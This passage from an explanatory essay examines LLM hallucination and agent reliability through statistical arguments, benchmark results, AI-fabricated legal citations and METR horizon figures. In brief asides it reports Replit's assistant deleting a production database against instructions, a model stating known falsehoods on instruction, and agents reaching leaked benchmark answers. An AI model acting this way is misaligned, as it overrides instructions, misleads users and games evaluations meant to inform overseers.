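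The model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly, because people who bring up a birthday there usually state it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how fast the training penalty would start to change if all the probabilities above the threshold were scaled up or down together. Whenever δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the penalty, so training tends to shrink δ. Training that makes a base model (one that has only been pretrained) good at prediction therefore also makes it guess.

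### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model will get wrong. If many of the species in a naturalist's sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

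The exact version holds with 99% probability. If *s* is the share of training examples that contain a fact found nowhere else, and *N* is the number of examples, then

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, the second term takes off only half a percentage point. The third takes off about 12 points if there are a million examples, which leaves a guarantee of about 8% when *s* is 20%. With a billion examples it takes off another half a point, and the guarantee is 19%.

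This fits ChatGPT's biography of Marcus quite well, since many documents describe his career but few if any mention his pets.

The theorem makes the simplifying assumptions that the facts are random and unrelated to each other, and that there is only one way to state each. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

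Some falsehoods have causes other than a lack of facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. Models also repeat errors from their training text and make mistakes on questions that look familiar but aren't, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead.

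This account partly supports Marcus, because it treats hallucination as a normal result of training rather than a bug that someone will eventually find. But it doesn't support his explanation of the cause. The mathematics doesn't depend on next-word prediction, the transformer architecture or the lack of a world model. Even a person who understood the world very well would be wrong 364 times in 365 if forced to guess a stranger's birthday. People do better mostly because they can decline to answer.

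### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training teaches models to decline to answer to some extent. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't gone further because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give it partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

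They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, it can expect this score from answering:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is only 70% sure, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline.

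The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One guesses on all 40 and ends up with 70 right and 30 wrong, while the other declines to answer them. Under ordinary grading, the model that guesses scores 70 and the other scores 60. Under the new rule, the model that guesses loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and scores −20, while the other still scores 60.

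Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists 2025 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with browsing turned off. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, and left about half the questions unanswered. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher.

That comparison also slightly weakens Kalai and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that a developer can train a model to decline to answer even while popular benchmarks penalize this. They argue from incentives and don't report an experiment in which new grading made a model more honest. The incentive is probably real, but users may also prefer a chatbot that always answers, and better benchmarks wouldn't change that.

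The rule also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, and there is decent evidence that models can. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of a model's uncertainty in its activations. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed that, after pretraining, the model's confidence closely matched its success rate. The match got worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. So a model may contain better information about how likely it is to be wrong than its answers reveal, though these tests did not measure agents' confidence over long tasks.

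### The proof that every model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that every LLM will hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. In its formal set-up, each question has exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if it gets any answer wrong. The proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

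The proof begins with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of every possible question. Each model's answers fill a row of a table. Xu and colleagues then make up a truth that contradicts Model 1 on Question 1, Model 2 on Question 2, and so on down the diagonal. With invented answers, the corner of the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
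| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Made-up truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues go further and choose a truth for each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. This is always possible because an answer in their set-up can be any string of text, so there is always one that none of those models has given. It wouldn't always be possible with yes-or-no questions. Model 20 is then wrong on Question 20 and every question after it. The argument also works for a list with a single model, so for any model there is a truth that it gets wrong infinitely often.

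The mathematics is correct, but it implies much less about chatbots than the title suggests. The proof defines the truth so that the models' answers are wrong. It doesn't show that they must be wrong about the actual world, where the facts about birthdays and chickens don't depend on what any model answers. And because the proof treats an LLM only as a computable function, it applies equally to any other program that has to learn the truth from examples, so it can't show that LLMs are worse than the alternatives. Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem for individual models doesn't apply once a system gets outside information about the truth, such as from a database or a search engine.

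A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask Question 1 half the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Model 20 is wrong on infinitely many questions, but together they come up about once in 500,000 times. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The diagonal result still holds, but the paper shows that enough good training data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

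Their reply has a weakness, because "enough" data may not exist. For facts that follow no pattern, a model would need to have seen nearly every fact that anyone was going to ask about, and Kalai and colleagues say it won't have. Still, Suzuki and colleagues are right that the diagonal argument doesn't explain a high error rate in practice, which must come from the data or the training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this when it treats a similar proof as showing that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

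Part of the argument does not apply to a model that can abstain, because the proof works by contradicting the model's answer. If a model says "I don't know" to Question 5, no choice of truth would make that a false statement about the world. Xu and colleagues grant that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but they add that once it answers any question outside its training data, someone can construct a truth that makes the answer wrong.

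Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids hallucination by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The example refutes the claim that no system can avoid hallucination, though this one would be a very limited chatbot. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In practice, developers have to decide how much a model should leave unanswered.

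Xu and colleagues make a more practical point about problems that take too long to compute. For example, a model asked to list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet must write 2ⁿ strings, which is over a million when *n* is 20. Neither a model nor a person can do this reliably for large *n*. The sensible response is again to decline, or to write a program.

### Error rates in late 2026

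A single "hallucination rate" can mislead badly, because a model can lower its error rate either by knowing more or by answering less. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 that keeps these apart. It has about 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and programming, and models have to answer from memory. The test reports three numbers:

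- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model does *not* get right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with nothing taken off for declining. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* set at 0.5.

Models' net scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in late 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46.

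Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% similarly determine the rest of its results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
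| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it also makes over four times as many false statements as the leader, Carbon. When Fable 5.1 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining about two-thirds of the time. If the scoring deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would get about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although Fable 5.1 might have declined more often if its instructions had mentioned the penalty.

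Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Since it is not among the top three on net score, it also got at most about 48% right. A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Argon and Carbon are more informative because they combine low error rates with a lot of knowledge. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn to decline questions they can't answer correctly.

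Newer models don't always abstain more often, however. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% right on a set of 100 hard questions without search, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was unsure about only 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 is also more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knows to be false if the system prompt tells it to and the harm seems low. Such statements come from following instructions, so teaching a model to admit ignorance wouldn't stop them.

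All these tests use questions chosen to be difficult. AIGazine reports that OpenAI also tested its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims about 0.8% of the time, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 7.3% and 8.8% for the two previous versions, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking. An AI model with web access graded the responses, so these figures depend partly on how well it checks facts. Even so, a major error in about one response in 17 is a lot for someone who asks a chatbot several questions a day, and the wording may not reveal the error.

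### Does search help?

Search should help most with rare facts. A network has trouble retaining a fact that appears in a single document, but one document is enough if the model can find and read it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they also explain why it won't eliminate them. If the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess, and search doesn't help with errors such as miscounting letters. The model can also misread a page, or the page can be wrong.

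In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. The tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Comparing these rates with the AA-Omniscience figures wouldn't measure the effect of search, because the questions and models are different. The tools are also old now. But their makers had built them for lawyers and connected them to legal databases, so the result is a reason not to assume that access to the right documents solves the problem.

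### Invented cases in court

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up, usually citations. In one early entry, Mata v. Avianca (June 2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT and the court found fabricated case law.

The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave 1,545 in early June 2026. By 10 October there were 2,184, according to Vaquill AI, 1,492 of them in the United States. These figures imply a roughly steady pace in 2026 of about five new entries a day, both before and after June.

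These numbers don't measure how often models invent cases. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the list leaves out inventions that no court noticed. If the use of AI in law has grown during 2026, as seems likely, a steady count might mean that the rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen. The count does show that, more than three years after the Avianca case, publicity hasn't stopped people from filing citations they haven't looked up, perhaps because an invented citation looks just like a real one.

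Invented cases are easy to catch because a program can look up whether a cited case exists. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and UNC Law Library mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Checking that a real case supports the argument is harder, and for now a lawyer still has to read the case.

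## Are newer models more reliable, or only more capable?

New models succeed at much harder tasks than old ones did, but critics doubt that this makes them dependable. A hard job usually has many steps, so small error rates compound, as in the longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Yann LeCun made this a general argument against LLMs in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model produces each token from the ones before it.) If each step fails with probability *e*, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is

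(1 − *e*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chance of failure stays the same whatever has happened before, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Coding agents often recover by running their code, reading the error message and trying again. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches 90% of its mistakes before they matter, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. This only works if something, such as a failed test, reveals the mistake while the agent can still undo it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

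Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task that it completes with probability *s* has about this many steps:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step task, and with 99.99%, on a 6,931-step task. On a test of single steps, the last improvement would be a gain of 0.09 percentage points, which looks like diminishing returns, even though the model can complete tasks ten times as long.

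### How models fail at long, easy tasks

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

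The models also made more errors per turn as the task went on. One possible reason was that the text had become longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were right, but they did worse the more wrong answers the transcript contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network trained to continue text, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models, because their error rate rose.

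The effect disappeared in reasoning versions of Qwen3, which did just as well at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. They also note that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh.

In another test, models had to add up many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without writing out their working, couldn't handle more than six. GPT-5, a reasoning model, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that accuracy would mean about one error every 9,750 steps. All these models are old now, and the researchers acknowledge that a long sum is much simpler than a real job. Still,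 the results make it hard to argue that compounding errors doom every model that writes one token at a time.

### A million steps without an error

A developer can hide a model's old mistakes from it instead of training it to ignore them. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method called atomic decomposition, in which the model receives only the current state of a puzzle and returns one move and the state that follows. Its earlier errors therefore can't influence it through the text of earlier moves. However, if nothing checks the moves, the method recreates the conditions of LeCun's formula, because each step is independent and a wrong state passes straight to the next one. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model would have to average fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing it.

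Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of that length in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, splits the work into single moves and has several model outputs vote on each one. Voting can greatly reduce errors if they are independent. If each vote is right 99% of the time, a majority of nine votes is wrong about once in 80 million moves, and the system has about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

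Errors are often not independent, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives a misleading estimate of how often they all fail at once. Sinha and colleagues also got only marginal improvements from majority voting, although their models voted on the result of many steps rather than on each step. The Tower of Hanoi suits voting unusually well because it divides into tiny moves with a known correct answer, and nobody knows how to divide a task like drafting a merger agreement that way.

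So MAKER shows that a system can avoid the failure LeCun's formula predicts, but it doesn't show that the model inside it can do so alone. Meyerson and colleagues largely agree with LeCun about the model alone. They argue that a model that must get every step right without help will almost surely fail once the task is long enough.

### One success in five, or five in five

The gap between capability and reliability can be wide even for a good agent. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs at a task, then in five independent runs it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), but all five times only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Researchers call these figures pass@5 and pass^5, respectively.

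Whether capability or reliability matters more depends on the job. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests cares about pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five runs succeeds. An airline that uses the agent to answer five customers needs all five answers to be right. For a 90% chance of that, the agent would have to succeed in 97.9% of runs.

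An agent that averages 80% on a benchmark might instead always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%. This agent would be much easier to use, because once people knew which tasks it fails, they could do those themselves. The usual benchmark score comes from one run of each task, so it would be about 80% for both agents.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

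Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their group at Princeton have made the most thorough attempt to measure the difference between reliability and capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

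Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the developer allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats and the names of tools. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They also had another model, GPT-4o, check the records of the runs for broken rules.

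They took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
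| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats and tools, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
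| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (using only the Brier score) and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

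### What improved

The main finding supports the critics. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Two of Princeton's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a closer comparison on the benchmark where models improved more:

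| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

That is a real improvement, although part of it may come from the amount of reasoning. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, and the plain version of GPT-5.2 probably used less reasoning, since the study also lists a version set to medium reasoning effort.

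GPT-5.5 looks much worse on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page gives it an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61, and the *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows only one of the 15 agents with a lower consistency. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two do. A score of 0.60 therefore implies that GPT-5.5 got different results across runs on between 42% and 62% of the tasks. The same calculation gives 18% to 27% on τ-bench.

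Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The agents handled server timeouts and reordered database columns well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when someone merely reworded the question. Users can't easily guard against that, because nobody can tell which wording will work.

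Other results favour the defenders. Stated confidence now matches success rates much better, especially in Claude models. Recent models also break fewer rules. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the early model had a compliance score of 0.36, so it broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%, but its violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The most common violation across the models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

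Better calibration doesn't mean that an agent can identify its own failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 80% confidence after every task, but a user would have no idea which answers to check. GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.844 on τ-bench. It would have scored 0.837 by reporting its average success rate of 79.5% every time, so its varying confidence was worth very little by this measure. On GAIA the ability to tell successes from failures has stagnated, and in some recent models it has got worse. (People and outside tools might predict an agent's failures better than the agent does, which is a separate question.)

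### How much weight the study can bear

An agent that fails a task all five times gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. If a new version succeeds four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36, although everyone would prefer the new version. Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of only 20.5% on τ-bench, but its outcome consistency is 0.76, nearly as high as GPT-5.2's. As models start to solve tasks they used to fail every time, their results on some of those tasks will vary for a while. A flat consistency score can therefore hide a lot of progress. The score is still useful, since a company can plan around tasks that always fail, but a model can become more dependable on the tasks it could already do without its score rising.

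Two corrections have also changed the study's measurements since its first version, but neither overturned the main finding. The original formula mistakenly gave a task zero for consistency unless all its runs ended the same way, which put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. With the corrected formula, the averages over both benchmarks range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, in some cases directly from copies of the benchmark online, and closed three such leaks.

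Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. The study used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each agent in only one harness. The safety scores depend on another language model's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks and doesn't try to measure alignment; whether variation between runs is itself a kind of misbehaviour is a separate question. The newest models in the study are already out of date, since it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

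### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, unless that accuracy is 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident every time without being wrong. They don't consider this a reason to work only on accuracy for now, because models are far from 100% and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

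The reply is sound for hard tasks, but users don't always give an agent the hardest task available. If models handle 99.99% of ordinary refund requests correctly, an airline won't care much that they are erratic on a newer, harder benchmark.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take this possibility more seriously in *New Paper*, a blog post about the earlier version of the study. They think reliability would stop being an issue for unsupervised high-stakes work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, but they don't believe LLM agents are on track for that. They also admit that reliability may be improving slowly only compared with accuracy. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, but the three writers don't expect that because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

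They are probably right that a straight line is the wrong model, but their alternative doesn't imply that progress will be slow. If each tenfold reduction in errors takes the same effort, the reductions could still come quickly while effort is growing fast. Sinha and colleagues' formula shows how much each reduction helps on long tasks. The study includes too few highly accurate models to show how long the next tenfold reduction will take.

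### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. This doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for that long.

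When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the tasks had to be almost 11 times shorter, at 27 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple model that predicts a smaller gap. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent might fail at a constant rate for every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The idea is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is LeCun's argument with minutes in place of tokens. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

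2^(−*t*/*h*)

This equals 80% when *t* is about 0.32*h*. For Opus 4.5, that puts the 80% time horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. For long tasks, the formula's predictions are too low. It predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 10% of tasks that take a person 16 hours, while the curve through METR's two figures gives about 33%.

An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, for instance because it has understood the problem by then, but differences between tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 50 hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but over the whole set its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes and its 50% horizon about 2 hours 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 3. The agent soon fails most of the tasks that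 suit it badly, so the attempts that last longer are mainly at tasks that suit it well.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that horizon curves can't separate these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can. It cites Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means that failure seems to become less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that this conclusion goes too far, because the apparent decline could be an effect of averaging, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

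If differences between tasks explain much of the gap, agents have surprising weaknesses on some short tasks. This fits the critics' complaint that nobody can predict whether a model will succeed at a task from how hard it looks to a person. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models can complete long tasks, because an agent that fails one task after ten minutes may work for hours on another without trouble.

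Horizons at 80% are growing quickly too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. If it had kept growing at that rate from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, it would have reached about two and a half hours by October 2026, though this is an extrapolation. This growth is evidence of better reliability as well as capability, since a model with a longer 80% horizon generally succeeds more often on tasks of a given length. It doesn't show whether a model will complete the same task five times in a row.

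METR has warned against reading too much into its figures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the 50% horizon of the same model, Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks long enough to test the best models.

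The curves also can't safely be extended to very high success rates, so they are of little use to a company that needs 99% reliability. For Opus 4.5, Ord's constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the curve through METR's two figures gives about seven seconds.

### How much reliability is enough?

An unreliable agent can still be very useful to someone who checks every result. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking the agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failed tasks, each task takes 40 minutes on average. At an 80% success rate, the average falls to 22 minutes. The agent saves time as long as it succeeds more than one time in six. This helps explain why coding assistants have become popular despite their mistakes, and why a 50% horizon is a reasonable thing to measure.

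The calculation assumes that the person notices every failure, but the lawyers who filed invented cases were also supposed to review their drafts. Checking can also take nearly as long as doing the work, for example when a subtle error could be anywhere in a long contract. And as an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and people may stop looking for them.

Agents need to be much more reliable when nobody reviews their work. If an agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day, an accuracy of 90% means 100 failures a day. At 99.9% there is one a day, and at 99.999% there is one every 100 days. Whether one failure a day is tolerable depends on its consequences. A customer can complain about a wrong refund, but other failures are more serious. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. They recommend that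 companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work alone. Marcus's case is much stronger for agents that work alone than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

A company also needs many tests to show that failures are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. Five runs of 26 airline tasks make 130 attempts. Even if an agent got all of them right, its true failure rate could still be above 2%.

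Pan and colleagues add that a claim about reliability means little unless it specifies what counts as a failure and the conditions under which the system will operate. They count it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. They also argue that test results may no longer apply after a company changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the affected tests each time, even if the new model scored higher on every public benchmark.

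## Can anyone tell in advance when a model will fail?

A company can work around a model's mistakes if it knows roughly where to expect them. Suppose two models each process 1,000 insurance claims and get 100 wrong. The first makes all its mistakes among 150 claims that a clerk can recognise as hard, perhaps because they involve more than one policy, so a reviewer can find them all by checking only those 150. The second model's mistakes could be anywhere, so the reviewer has to check all 1,000. At six minutes per claim, that takes 100 hours instead of 15.

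Making fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily compensate for being unpredictable. If a third model makes only 20 mistakes but scatters them, a reviewer who checks 150 claims at random will miss about 17. The first model makes five times as many mistakes, yet the reviewer catches them all. Predictability stops mattering only when mistakes are so rare or so harmless that nobody needs to look for them. For other work, critics need only show that nobody can identify in advance the cases where LLMs will fail, even if those cases are uncommon.

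### Mistakes on easy questions

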